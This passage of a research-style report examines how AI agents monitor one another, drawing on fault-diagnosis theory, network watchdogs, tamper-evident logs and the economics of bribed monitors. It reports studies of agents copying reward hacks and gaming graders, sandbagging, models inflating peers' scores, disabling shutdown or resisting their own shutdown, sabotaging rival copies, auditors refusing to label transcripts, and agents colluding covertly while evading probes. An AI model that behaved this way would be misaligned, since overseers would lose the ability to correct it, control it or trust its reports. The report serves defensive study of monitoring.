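So far we have assumed that a sound tester is always right. Suppose A and B are faulty again, but E misses what B did and vouches for B. To avoid attention, B gives only correct verdicts on C and D. D and E still accuse A. The only explanation that fits these verdicts with at most two faulty agents is now that A acted alone, so the owner removes A and keeps B. Only two agents test B, and one of them is its accomplice, so a single mistake by E is enough to hide B's fault. If E misses 10% of what it reads, B escapes about one time in ten.

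*Probabilistic Diagnosis of Multiprocessor Systems* (Lee and Shin, 1994) surveys methods that allow for such mistakes. These methods replace the limit $t$ with the probability $f$ that a unit is faulty and the probability $p$ that a sound tester catches a faulty unit. Tests often miss faults in practice because more than 80% of the faults in real computers come and go.

One of these methods labels a unit faulty if the number of accusations against it exceeds

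$$k = \tfrac12\, m\,\bigl(f + p(1-f)\bigr),$$

where $m$ is the number of its testers. With ten testers, $f$ = 1% and $p$ = 90%, the threshold is about 4.5, so it takes five accusations. The method then counts every verdict from a labelled unit as an accusation, and repeats until no more units cross the threshold. It needs plenty of testers. In the survey's nine-unit example, each unit has only two, the threshold is 0.9, and the method ends up labelling all nine units faulty.

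The number of testers per agent also has to grow with the network, though slowly. Suppose a tester is useless 20% of the time, either because it is faulty or because it misses the fault. If 1,000 agents have three testers each, about eight of them have no useful tester. The expected number falls to 0.3 with five testers each and to about 0.01 with seven. Each time the network grows fivefold, each agent needs one more tester to keep the risk the same. Lee and Shin show more generally that if the total number of tests for $N$ units grows more slowly than $N \log N$, the chance of classifying every unit correctly falls to zero as the network grows.

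Repeating a test can substitute for adding testers. *Noisy Corruption Detection* (Alweiss, 2019) studies a network whose honest members err with a fixed probability each time they answer, independently of their earlier answers. If that probability is 10%, the majority of nine answers is wrong 0.09% of the time. Repetition probably helps AI monitors much less, since Dong's AI auditor missed many of the same defects on every reading.

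Different testers' mistakes may not be independent either. Lee and Shin call this a serious limitation, because every method they cover for imperfect tests assumes independence.

Huang, Agarwal and Thulasiraman (1998), in *Diagnosis of Clustered Faults and Wafer Testing*, make a related assumption, that two faulty chips rarely produce the same wrong answers. Their method gives neighbouring chips the same job and compares the answers. Chips that agree form a group, and in the simplest version any group of three or more is treated as sound. This works even when well over half the chips are faulty.

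Kim and colleagues found that AI models often produce the same wrong answer, so models that share an error could form a faction and be mistaken for sound ones.

### Watchdogs in wireless networks

In many networks the members can't stop work to run formal tests, so they have to judge one another by their ordinary behaviour. *Mitigating Routing Misbehavior in Mobile Ad Hoc Networks* (Marti, Giuli and colleagues, 2000) describes a scheme of this kind for portable radios that relay one another's messages. A radio may agree to forward messages and then drop them, for example to save its battery.

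Suppose a message has to go from A through B to C. After sending it to B, A keeps a copy and listens. If A hears B transmit the same message, it deletes the copy. If it hears nothing within a time limit, it adds one to B's failure count. Once the count passes a threshold, A reports B to the original sender, which then looks for a route that avoids B.

Marti and colleagues simulated 50 radios, of which up to 40% dropped every message they were supposed to forward. With the watchdog and the new routing, more than 80% of messages still arrived on average. When the radios moved constantly, the scheme delivered up to 27% more than the ordinary protocol, while routing traffic rose from 12% to 24% of data traffic.

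The paper lists six kinds of case that the watchdog can get wrong. Each has a fairly close equivalent in the web shop.

| Case | What happens between the radios | Similar case in the web shop |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous collision | Another signal drowns out B, so A can't hear whether B forwarded the message | An outage destroys part of a log |
| Receiver collision | A hears B transmit, but another signal stops C from receiving the message | A log shows a backup leaving, but the storage company never receives it |
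| Limited power | B transmits strongly enough for A to hear but too weakly for C | An agent runs the backup command with a setting that copies nothing |
| False accusation | A reports B for dropping messages that B forwarded | An agent reports a colleague that did its job |
| Collusion | B forwards the message to C and stays silent when C drops it | D stays silent about E's private purchase |
| Partial dropping | B drops too few messages to reach the threshold | An agent skips one safety check in twenty |

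The two kinds of collision and the weak transmission are coverage gaps because A hears the same thing whether or not the message gets through. A receipt from C would help A tell the difference. Receipts can also expose a false accusation. If A reports B for dropping messages, but the sender keeps getting receipts from the destination along the same route, B must be forwarding the messages.

Marti and colleagues do not solve the problem of collusion, but they suggest that routes may need to avoid placing two untrusted radios next to each other. The faulty radios in their simulations all acted alone and dropped every message, so the good results are little evidence of how well the method handles radios that collude, drop messages selectively or lower their transmission power.

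The watchdogs also raised false alarms, averaging 111 per 200-second run when the radios moved constantly and none of them misbehaved. These did little harm, because the sender could usually find another route and the radios they flagged were often badly placed anyway. Stopping an AI agent in the middle of a task because of a false alarm would usually do more harm.

### Accusations that anyone can check

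When a watchdog accuses a radio, the sender mostly has to take its word. PeerReview, a system for networks of computers, instead requires the accuser to produce evidence that others can verify. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, describe how it works:

1. Each computer keeps a log of the messages it sends and receives. Every entry has a hash, which is a short fingerprint calculated from the entry and the hash before it:
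$$h_k = H\bigl(h_{k-1} \,\|\, s_k \,\|\, t_k \,\|\, H(c_k)\bigr).$$
Here $H$ is the function that calculates the fingerprint, $s_k$, $t_k$ and $c_k$ are the entry's number, type and content, and $\|$ means joining them together. Anyone who alters an old entry changes all the later hashes.
2. The sender of a message signs its latest hash and attaches it, and the recipient does the same in its acknowledgement. Each now has proof of what the other has logged.
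3. A dishonest computer might keep separate logs for different partners. To prevent this, computers forward the signed hashes they receive to the sender's witnesses, a group of other computers that check it. The witnesses then demand a single log that matches all the hashes.
4. The witnesses regularly feed the inputs in the log to a reference copy of the computer's program. If the outputs differ from those in the log, the signed log is proof of misbehaviour.
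5. If a computer doesn't answer a request, the others treat it as suspect until it does.

PeerReview never declares a correct computer faulty, even if all of that computer's witnesses are faulty, because they can't forge its signature. Catching misbehaviour is harder, because every computer must either be correct or have at least one correct witness, and the misbehaviour must affect a correct computer. Under those conditions, PeerReview eventually exposes at least one of the computers responsible or leaves it permanently under suspicion. The 1967 model needed an honest majority, but PeerReview needs only one honest witness for each faulty computer, because that witness's evidence convinces the others no matter how many faulty witnesses disagree.

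The computer that PeerReview exposes may be an accomplice rather than the original culprit. If two faulty computers exchange a message that doesn't affect any correct computer, PeerReview may expose neither. In the web shop, D and E could leave their agreement about the private purchase out of both logs. The logs also can't show whether outside information was true. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. They also warn that this kind of checking isn't enough when a fault does irreversible damage, because it detects the fault only afterwards.

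Checking takes a lot of computing power because every witness repeats the work of the computer it checks. With two witnesses per file server, each server could handle only about a third of its usual requests. OpenAI's figure for AI monitoring is lower, at roughly 20%. In an e-mail network with five witnesses per computer, checking raised average traffic per computer from 18.0 to 80.5 kilobits per second.

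The number of witnesses also limits how large the system can grow. If up to a fraction $\varphi$ of $N$ computers may be faulty, each computer needs about $\varphi N$ witnesses to guarantee at least one correct witness, and the extra traffic per computer grows with $N^2$. Haeberlen and colleagues estimated that, with 10% of computers faulty, the e-mail system could support about 130 computers on home internet connections.

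A guarantee with a small chance of failure is much cheaper. If witnesses are a random selection, the chance that all $\psi$ of a computer's witnesses are faulty is about $\varphi^{\psi}$. To keep the chance of this happening anywhere in the network below $P$, it is enough to have

$$\psi \approx \frac{\ln(N/P)}{\ln(1/\varphi)}.$$

For 10,000 computers, with $\varphi$ = 10% and $P$ at one in a million, this gives 10 witnesses instead of 1,000. If computers also forward only a random selection of the signed hashes, the e-mail system could grow beyond 10,000 computers.

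### Which assumptions AI models break

Most of these schemes work best when faults are few and arise independently. That is a reasonable assumption for chips that wear out, but AI agents are often copies of one model and so share its flaws. In the five-agent example, the verdicts were also consistent with C, D and E all lying. If those three run on the same model, the owner can't dismiss that possibility as unlikely.

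For flaws of this kind, the number of models matters more than the number of agents. A hundred agents built on two models are much like two units. The agents on each model can vouch for one another and accuse all the rest, and nobody can tell from the verdicts which model is flawed. Three models would be enough if at most one were flawed, but even models from different developers share many errors. Lee and Shin mention a version of the theory that replaces the number $t$ with a list of the groups that may be faulty together, which suits AI monitors better if somebody can measure those groups.

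Shared flaws also undermine the calculation for PeerReview's witnesses. If faults are independent, the chance that ten witnesses are all faulty is one in ten billion, but a single flaw in a model they share can make all ten faulty at once.

The 1967 model also treats each unit as either sound or faulty for the whole round of tests, whichever unit tests it. An AI agent can behave well on one task and badly on the next, or behave differently when a particular monitor is reading its log. A monitor's accuracy can also depend on whose work it reads, so a monitor that is right about three agents may be wrong about a fourth. The bias that Goel and colleagues found towards models with similar mistakes could have the same effect as vouching for an accomplice, without any intent to deceive. The owner can use planted test cases to measure how accurate each monitor is with each agent, but the diagnosis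 then needs many more measurements than it would with a single value of $p$.

PeerReview needs a program that always gives the same output for the same input, while AI models usually choose their words partly at random. Recording the random choices can solve this if the witness's computer reproduces the calculation exactly. A more serious problem is that a witness would naturally check an AI agent against another copy of the same model. If the model tends to rig tests, the copy will rig them too, and the outputs will match. Replaying the log can show that the agent ran the right model and that nobody altered the record, but not that the agent's behaviour was acceptable.

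Haeberlen and colleagues suggest that some systems could keep the tamper-evident logs but replace the replay with another check. For example, an AI monitor could read the logs. An agent still couldn't show different records to different monitors. But other agents couldn't verify the monitor's verdict by repeating a calculation, so a lying monitor could approve a bad log or condemn a good one. The owner would again need enough independent monitors to outvote it. The stronger guarantee would hold only for violations that a simple program can confirm from the signed records, such as a payment with no matching approval.

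## Do AI agents report one another or cover for one another?

All the methods for identifying faulty agents need some members to report what they see. In the web shop, D recognised E's private purchase and kept quiet because the two had a deal. But an agent can stay silent about a colleague for other reasons, which call for different remedies. Suppose C rigs its tests and B, which reads them, reports nothing.

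| Explanation | What happened | A test that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | B saw the trick work and now uses it too | Give B the same task with and without C's trick in view |
| Leniency | B recognised the trick but went easy on C | Have B judge identical work, changing only who made it or what a bad verdict would lead to |
| Shared error | B took the tests for genuine | Have B judge the tests with no tie to C and nothing at stake |
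| Agreed silence | B recognised the trick and promised C not to report it | Remove the channel in which they made the deal |

### Copying a teammate's cheat

The evidence is strongest for imitation. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, fixing the design and analysis of each in advance. Every agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always fails. Vaid told agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code to pass the faulty test anyway.

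Most of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. Working alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of submissions, where an automatic label marked code that passed the visible tests as accepted. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A later experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

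| Model | No cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Luna's 44% is probably so high because, under the team instructions, code that passed the visible tests would count as accepted. In another experiment, 30 of 68 agents cheated before seeing any teammate's work when their instructions included that rule, compared with 4 of 68 when they did not. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. Even when it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

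When an agent sees that a teammate's cheat was accepted, it learns a method that works and gets a sign that cheating is allowed. To separate these effects, Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels. Adding one line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Approval therefore affected copying, but most agents still used the method even when told the approval had been reversed.

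The largest experiment had twelve networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. Vaid planted one cheater and 64 honest agents in each network. Where the honest agents posted no warnings, cheating on one problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, all 3,055 submissions followed the rule. Cheating can therefore spread through a large network from a single cheater, but whether it does depends heavily on the task.

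In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small models until they cheated, then gave their code to other models as reference material. The cheat that spread most was a settings file that makes failing tests appear as passed. After seeing ten examples, Claude Opus 4.7 used a cheat in 85% of its submissions, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77%, Claude Opus 5 in 17% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. The Claude models copied more than the GPT model, the reverse of Vaid's result, so neither study supports a general ranking of developers. However, GPT-5.5 cheated in about 25% of cases when its first attempt failed and it could revise its code.

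Hu and colleagues also worked out when copying dies out. Suppose each agent sees $k$ earlier submissions that passed the tests, and a small share $x$ of these are cheats. The chance that it sees a cheat is about $kx$. If it does, it cheats successfully with probability $\theta$. If agents otherwise solve the task honestly with probability $u$, the share of cheats among the next round's passing submissions is about

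$$x' \approx \frac{k\theta}{u}\,x.$$

Cheating spreads if $k\theta/u$ is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. With five examples and $\theta$ = 10%, cheating spreads when $u$ is below 50%. Hard tasks are therefore riskier, because they produce fewer honest solutions to dilute the cheats. In chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents on hard tasks, one cheat became more common after the original cheater had left, and the comments defending it became more persuasive.

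A reviewer that blocks 80% of cheats and wrongly rejects 10% of honest solutions would multiply the spreading factor by 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. The reduction depends on the blocked code disappearing from the shared record. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

Ivy Zhang (2026), in *The Troy Moment*, told GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash that another agent had edited a protected test file, and none of them copied it. The other agent had gone unpunished in 53 runs, and somebody had blocked or reversed the edit in 51. The sample is small. If the true rate were 5%, 53 runs would still produce no edits about one time in fifteen. Her agents also only heard about the edit, whereas Vaid's saw working code, and some of her instructions said that a peer's behaviour does not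 give permission. A false claim of approval had more effect. Sol edited the file in 2 of 7 runs when it had convenient tools and a message said that somebody in charge had approved the edit.

### Agents that objected

Some agents object when others cheat, but their objections don't help if nobody can act on them. Clark, in *Import AI 472*, summarises a 2026 Google DeepMind study by Paglieri and colleagues in which 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 mathematics problems. The agents had a public board, private messages and a shared library that published every accepted proof. They were instructed not to cheat. After about an hour and 37 correct solutions, one agent found a way to trick the automatic grader. Over the next 27 minutes, agents used the trick to "solve" the other 34 problems.

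The study classified 9% of the agents as exploiting the grader readily and 5% as exploiting it after some hesitation. Another 24% refused and raised the alarm, and 62% never noticed the exploit. Among the agents that noticed, more objected than cheated. The objectors filed bug reports, posted public accusations and proposed repairs to the grader, and one announced that it would stop working until the organisers restored integrity.

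But nobody was reading the feedback channel at the time. A person who checked it once an hour would have had only a 45% chance of looking during those 27 minutes. The agents also had no way to dispute a result, remove a false proof from the library or penalise a cheat.

All 100 agents ran on the same model but behaved differently, so a shared model doesn't guarantee shared conduct. According to Clark, some agents decided the threatened penalty was a bluff after seeing the grader accept false proofs. Others gave up on honest work because cheating agents kept taking the problems they were trying to solve. Agents in the study both copied the trick and reported it. There was no sign that they had agreed to stay silent, since the trick spread through a library that every agent could read. The study covers a single run, so the 24% figure may not carry over to other settings.

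Vaid's experiments suggest that the objections also failed because they came after the grader had accepted the cheats. He planted warnings from honest agents. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when a teammate's cheat had no label, and 82% did when the record showed it as accepted. In another experiment with unlabelled code and one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 when there was one and 2 when there were two.

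Where the objection appeared also mattered. A note in the shared record, above an honest agent's code, barely reduced copying (78 of 84 agents copied, compared with 81 without the note). These results measure the effect of warnings, but not how often agents would write them unprompted. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a faulty test, which is easier than accusing a teammate.

Instructions affect reporting too. When Zhang's instructions stated what was off limits, Claude Fable 5.1 referred the problem to a human in all 27 runs that mentioned another agent's edit. With an older wording that told agents to stop if the tests were flawed, it referred the problem in only 6 of 14. An operator who wants reports should probably ask for them instead of relying on an agent that merely refuses to take part.

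Agents can also fail to pass on important information even when they have nobody to protect. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of four Claude agents chose between two options, such as candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, while facts known only to individual members showed the other was better. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups running on the other models 17–36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right. The web shop's split leak has the same structure, so letting A's and D's monitors communicate would not guarantee that they combine the two halves.

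### How reliable are AI auditors?

A model that copies a cheat while working on a task can still recognise it when reviewing. The AI reviewer in Vaid's experiment ran on the same model as the workers, GPT-5.6 Luna, and rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Shared error is therefore a poor explanation for the workers' cheating. The result also supports assigning monitoring to agents that have no task of their own to finish.

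*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) tested five models as auditors, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on transcripts that people at METR had already labelled. When wrongly flagging 5% of harmless transcripts, the best auditors caught nearly all cheating on tests and around 80% of sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. Researchers typically produce sandbagging examples by telling a model to sabotage a task and then deleting the instruction from its reasoning, so natural cases may be easier or harder to spot.

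A false-alarm rate of 5% is high when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts are bad. The auditor flags 80 of them and 495 harmless ones, so only 14% of its flags are right. Hall and Thompson conclude that these auditors aren't suitable where it is important to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. If an auditor flags a share $f$ of all transcripts, catches a share $c$ of the bad ones and wrongly flags a share $a$ of the rest, the share that is bad is

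$$p = \frac{f-a}{c-a}.$$

In the example, this gives the correct answer, 1%. But if the company believes the false-alarm rate is 5% and it is really 5.5%, the company would still estimate 1% from the same 575 flags, when the true rate of misbehaviour is about 0.3%. When misbehaviour is rare, even the estimate depends on measuring false alarms very precisely.

Misleading evidence can also make a reviewer less reliable. In Hu and colleagues' study, separate verifier agents blocked most cheats, but most verifiers let more through when they could see that the code had passed the official tests. The error comes from a shared false source, like the forged invoices in Zanolini's payment study. Hiding the test result removes that influence, although even the strictest verifiers rejected some genuine solutions.

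According to Hall and Thompson, when METR used AI to analyse the Hugging Face incident, its investigators found that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Both GPT-5.6 Sol and the agents under investigation were OpenAI's, but METR's observation doesn't show whether another company's model would have done better. Hall and Thompson call it an open question whether models favour others from the same company, and they have only begun to study it.

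Some auditors don't return a verdict. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to label the transcripts, though Hall and Thompson suspect a different prompt would have solved this. A company that counts a refusal as "no problem found" would accidentally create a coverage gap.

### Protecting another model

The most striking evidence of leniency comes from tests in which doing the job properly would get another model shut down. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues tested eight models this way, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The prompts described past dealings with the other model but didn't tell the models to protect it. All eight sometimes acted to save it, for example by making deliberate errors or disabling the shutdown process, and they did so more for peers that had been cooperative.

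*From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026) reports that models in the study inflated a peer's evaluation scores to keep it above the shutdown threshold, which is the behaviour most relevant to monitoring. It also reports that Gemini 3 Pro disabled the shutdown mechanism in up to 95% of trials. That figure is a maximum for one model under favourable conditions, so it is weak evidence of how often an ordinary monitor would inflate a score.

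Prompts that stress that the model must reach its goal can produce this kind of behaviour. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), a Google DeepMind team found that scheming for self-preservation almost vanished when prompts left out such language. Song, one of the researchers on the peer-preservation study, told Fortune that her team's prompts had not included such language.

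*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication, casts doubt on the idea that models are especially loyal to other AI systems. It replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, the AI received no more protection than the human. The models may simply be reluctant to cause serious harm to whomever they are grading. If so, an easy precaution is not to tell the monitor what a low score leads to.

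Not all models protect their peers. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Rundong Yang gave four older models decisions about shutting down themselves or a peer. Some overrode the instruction, some refused on principle and some complied fully. Some models also protected themselves more when a peer was present. GPT-4o resisted its own shutdown in 1% of cases without a peer and 43% with one, while Gemini 3 Flash's rate rose from 2% to 83%.

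In other situations, models attack their peers. Anthropic told three copies of a Claude model to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about one another. Every model it tested began to sabotage its rivals, for instance by disabling their accounts or running scripts that repeatedly killed their programs. Most conflicts between copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never resolved, while 98% of those between copies of Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Running on the same model therefore doesn't make agents allies when their instructions conflict.

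Experiments suggest that one untrusted model monitoring another can catch real misbehaviour, but may also deliberately let its partner's work through.

### Detecting an agreement from inside the models

Agents that act alike haven't necessarily agreed on anything. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their first code branch the same name. In a pricing game, agents with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round, but agents without one still matched prices to the penny by watching a public list. A monitor that searches for messages about a deal would find only the agents that used the private channel.

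There is less direct evidence that agents agree to stay silent about misconduct. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* cites a study in which agents that reviewed each other's work colluded without being instructed to. In the paper's own simulations, agents running on Qwen3-14B received a secret plan to rig a committee's vote and were told that joining was optional. Of the 2,362 agents that made a clear choice, 1,802 (76%) either agreed in private or voted as the plan required. These results show how readily one small model accepts an invitation to collude, but they don't show how often agents would issue one.

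Such deals can be hard to find in the transcript. In 57% of the instructed attempts, no colluder argued for the rigged outcome in public before the vote. Researchers have therefore looked at activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads and writes. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, trained a probe, a simple classifier, to separate the activations of agents that had orders to collude from those of honest agents. The probe gives each agent a score $s$. One way to combine the scores of a group of four, two of whom may be colluding, is

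$$S = \tfrac12\,(s_1+s_2) - \tfrac12\,(s_3+s_4),$$

where $s_1$ is the highest score and $s_4$ the lowest. A large $S$ means that two agents stand apart from the rest.

The hardest test was a blackjack game in which one agent counted cards and signalled to a partner through ordinary table talk, using a code they had invented beforehand. Detection is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a random colluding group scores higher than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The best method reached an AUROC of 0.99 or 1.00 on each of four open-weight models. According to Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?*, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged every game when the researchers told it to look for suspicious behaviour in the conversation, so its verdicts did not distinguish colluding groups from honest ones.

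The test had only 20 honest games, and even no false alarms in 20 games would be consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 14%. The best method also varied between tasks, and a company would have to choose one before knowing which would work. The probes transferred only partly to games in which agents colluded without being instructed to. They also require access to a model's internals, so a company can't use them on agents it reaches through another developer's service.

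*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* raises a more basic objection, that such probes mostly detect the instruction to collude. The published method scored 0.46, no better than guessing, at distinguishing colluders from agents that had received the same instruction and refused. A probe trained on both groups scored 1.00, but this fell to 0.61 when the researchers removed the instruction from the model's input. Used as an alarm, the original probe would flag agents that had refused to collude.

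The decision itself does leave some trace. A probe trained on agents that had all received the same invitation to collude could still distinguish those that joined from those that refused, with an AUROC of 0.73, after the researchers removed the invitation. Before the vote, it caught 45% of collusion attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If 10 of 10,000 discussions involved collusion, it would find four or five of them and raise about 100 false alarms. The probe is accurate enough to help decide which logs to read first, but far too inaccurate to justify removing an agent without other evidence.

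## Does watching one another make collusion easier?

When D agreed to keep quiet about the private purchase, E had to trust D to keep its word. Colluders can't go to court over a broken promise, so they have to notice a breach and punish it themselves. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) explains that this is easier when a small group deals with one another repeatedly and each member can see what the others do. Agents that read one another's logs fit this description closely. But the same logs could also let an honest agent discover the deal.

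### When a bargain holds

Suppose D and E each gain 3 points per round while both keep their bargain. An agent that breaks it gets 5 points in that round, for instance because the owner rewards it for reporting the other. The bargain then ends, and each gets 1 point in every later round. Let $\delta$, between 0 and 1, be the weight an agent puts on the next round compared with the current one. $\delta$ is low if the agent cares little about the future or expects the arrangement to end soon.

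Keeping the bargain is worth $3 + 3\delta + 3\delta^2 + \dots = 3/(1-\delta)$. Breaking it is worth 5 now and 1 in each later round. The bargain therefore holds if

$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}, \qquad\text{which simplifies to}\qquad \delta \ge \tfrac12.$$

Slow or poor observation makes the bargain harder to sustain. If the other agent notices a breach only after two rounds, the agent that broke the bargain collects 5 points twice. The condition becomes $\delta^2 \ge \tfrac12$, so the weight has to be at least 0.71. With a delay of ten rounds, it has to be at least 0.93.

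A breach may also go unnoticed. If the partner notices it with probability $p$ each round, the condition is $\delta(1+p) \ge 1$. An honest agent may also expose the bargain, with probability $h$ each round, and leave both colluders with 1 point per round from then on. Together these give

$$\delta\,(1-h)\,(1+p) \;\ge\; 1.$$

Mutual monitoring can raise both $p$ and $h$. E can't currently read D's log, so it would probably learn of a report by D only when the owner acted. Suppose $\delta$ is 0.8, $p$ is 10% and nobody else could expose the deal. The left side is then 0.88, and the bargain fails. If the owner now lets every agent read every log, $p$ might rise to 80%. The bargain would then hold unless the other three agents had at least a 31% chance of exposing it in each round. To expose it, they would have to recognise the purchase as a violation and report it, and they might not, for several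 reasons given in earlier sections.

The owner doesn't have to accept both effects, because an honest monitor needs to see what its colleagues do, while a colluder needs to see whether its partner has reported it. The agents could therefore read one another's work logs but send their reports to a collector that none of them can read. The owner's response could still give the reporter away, particularly if only one agent had seen the purchase. Waiting to act on several reports at once would make it harder to tell who had reported, but any harm would continue in the meantime.

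Competition authorities already separate useful transparency from the kind that helps a cartel. In an open auction, bidders can see a rival break an agreement and punish that rival immediately, so antitrust practitioners often recommend sealed bids. Idowu and colleagues also describe a European case in which container shipping companies had publicly announced intended price rises. The European Commission made the companies stop publishing non-binding intentions but did not fine them.

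### When a monitor can be bought

Economists have studied bribery of monitors mostly among people. *Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2017) credits Jean Tirole's 1986 work with starting the literature on this kind of collusion. An owner employs a supervisor to see what the owner can't. This gives a worker with something to hide a reason to pay the supervisor for silence, and the supervisor may accept.

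A reward for reporting has to outbid that payment. Suppose E would lose 100 if D reported it, and D has a 10% chance that somebody will then wrongly accuse it and cost it 100. A reward below 110 leaves D and E jointly better off if E buys D's silence. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, gives the general condition,

$$R \;\ge\; P_{\text{accused}} + \alpha\,P_{\text{monitor}},$$

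where $R$ is the monitor's reward, the two $P$s are the penalties, and $\alpha$ is the chance of a wrongful accusation against the monitor.

Large rewards also tempt monitors to invent accusations, so a second monitor has to check the accusations, and a third has to check the second. Suppose an invented accusation leads to a penalty 80% of the time. The penalty must be at least 1.25 times the reward to deter it. The second monitor's reward must be at least as large as that penalty, or the first monitor could bribe it. Rewards must therefore grow by at least 25% at each level, which makes them more than nine times as large after ten levels. Strulovici proves that if investigations are imperfect and rewards have a ceiling, nobody in the chain investigates and reports honestly.

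Closing a chain of monitors into a circle does not obviously help prevent collusion. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a circle in which B monitors A, C checks B's monitoring, and A checks C's. Strulovici considers this arrangement vulnerable to collusion because monitors gain indirect control over their own monitors. The web shop's five agents, which read one another's logs in a ring, are in much the same position.

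Strulovici's proof assumes that monitors have no ethical motives and that any two neighbours can strike a deal. As the previous section describes, some AI agents do report misconduct without reward. One reliably honest monitor would be enough to end the chain, but the owner would need to know which monitor it was.

#### An outside auditor and secret stakes

Fred Kofman and Jacques Lawarrée (1993) considered adding an auditor who has no ties to the supervisor or the worker. Even if the auditor checks only some cases, a supervisor who stays silent risks being caught. Ortner and Chassang's model shows how large a bribe would offset this risk. Suppose a worker gains 50 from a violation and would lose 100 if the monitor reported it. False reports are discovered 20% of the time, and the monitor then loses its pay. If that pay is 250, the monitor expects to lose 50 by lying, so it demands a bribe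 of at least 50, which leaves the worker with nothing to gain from the violation.

Their model also shows that it can be much cheaper to vary the pay at random and keep it secret from the worker. Let the share of monitors that would accept a bribe of $\tau$ be

$$\frac{50}{100-\tau} \quad\text{for } \tau \text{ from 0 to 50.}$$

A worker who offers a bribe of 25 succeeds two times out of three. It gains 25 when the bribe works and loses 50 when it doesn't, so it breaks even on average, as it would with any other offer in this range. The monitors' pay averages about 77 instead of 250, a saving of 69%.

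This doesn't always work. Ortner and Chassang show that adding more randomness can make matters worse if monitors already have private reasons to refuse bribes. It also requires that monitors be unable to prove to the worker what they stand to lose. In a network where agents read one another's instructions, the worker could look that up.

Secretly varying how much monitors stand to lose can also show whether they are hiding violations. If workers don't know how much their monitor stands to lose, they should misbehave equally often under every monitor. So if monitors with more to lose report more violations, some of the others are probably suppressing reports. A fall in total reports would be ambiguous, because it could mean fewer violations or more bribery.

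#### Asking for a violation in secret

An owner also has to make sure that a monitor does its checks. Rahman (2010), in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, gives the example of a restaurant owner who employs somebody to check the till each night. If the owner pays for every report of a mismatch, the employee can invent one. If the owner pays the same whatever the report, the employee has no reason to count the money. Rahman proposes that the owner occasionally take money from the till and pay only if the report matches what the owner did.

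The same idea works for a worker and a monitor. Suppose the owner asks the worker to do its job 90% of the time and secretly asks it to shirk the other 10%. The monitor earns 1.11 for correctly reporting work, 10 for correctly reporting shirking, and nothing for a wrong report. If it guesses, it earns 1 on average, whichever answer it gives. If it checks, it earns 2 on average but spends 1 in effort, which leaves it no better off than guessing, so slightly higher payments make checking worthwhile. If the owner wants the worker to shirk only 1% of the time, the payment for catching it has to rise to 100.

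This differs from an ordinary planted test case because the worker takes part and knows about the test. Rahman admits that the scheme is vulnerable to collusion, since the worker could tell the monitor what the owner had asked for. Payments can discourage a worker from giving the answer away for free, but with only one worker they can't stop the monitor from buying it. Rahman finds that adding a second worker allows payments that resist collusion.

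Mutual monitoring could defeat the test without any bribe, because tests are harder to hide from agents that can see more. If the web shop's owner asks E to make an unapproved purchase and D can read E's instructions, D will see that the purchase is a test. The owner would have to hide such requests from D, or plant a record that E doesn't know about either.

### Can extra guards make a site less secure?

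More monitors should make bribery harder, because a colluder has more of them to buy. Political scientist Scott Sagan questioned this reasoning after the attacks of September 2001, when experts were urging the US to put more guards at its nuclear facilities. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that such efforts could backfire and increase the risks they were supposed to reduce. He described three ways this could happen:

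- One of the extra guards may be working for the attackers, and a single insider may be enough to defeat the whole force.
- Each guard may make less effort in the belief that somebody else will act, which Sagan calls social shirking.
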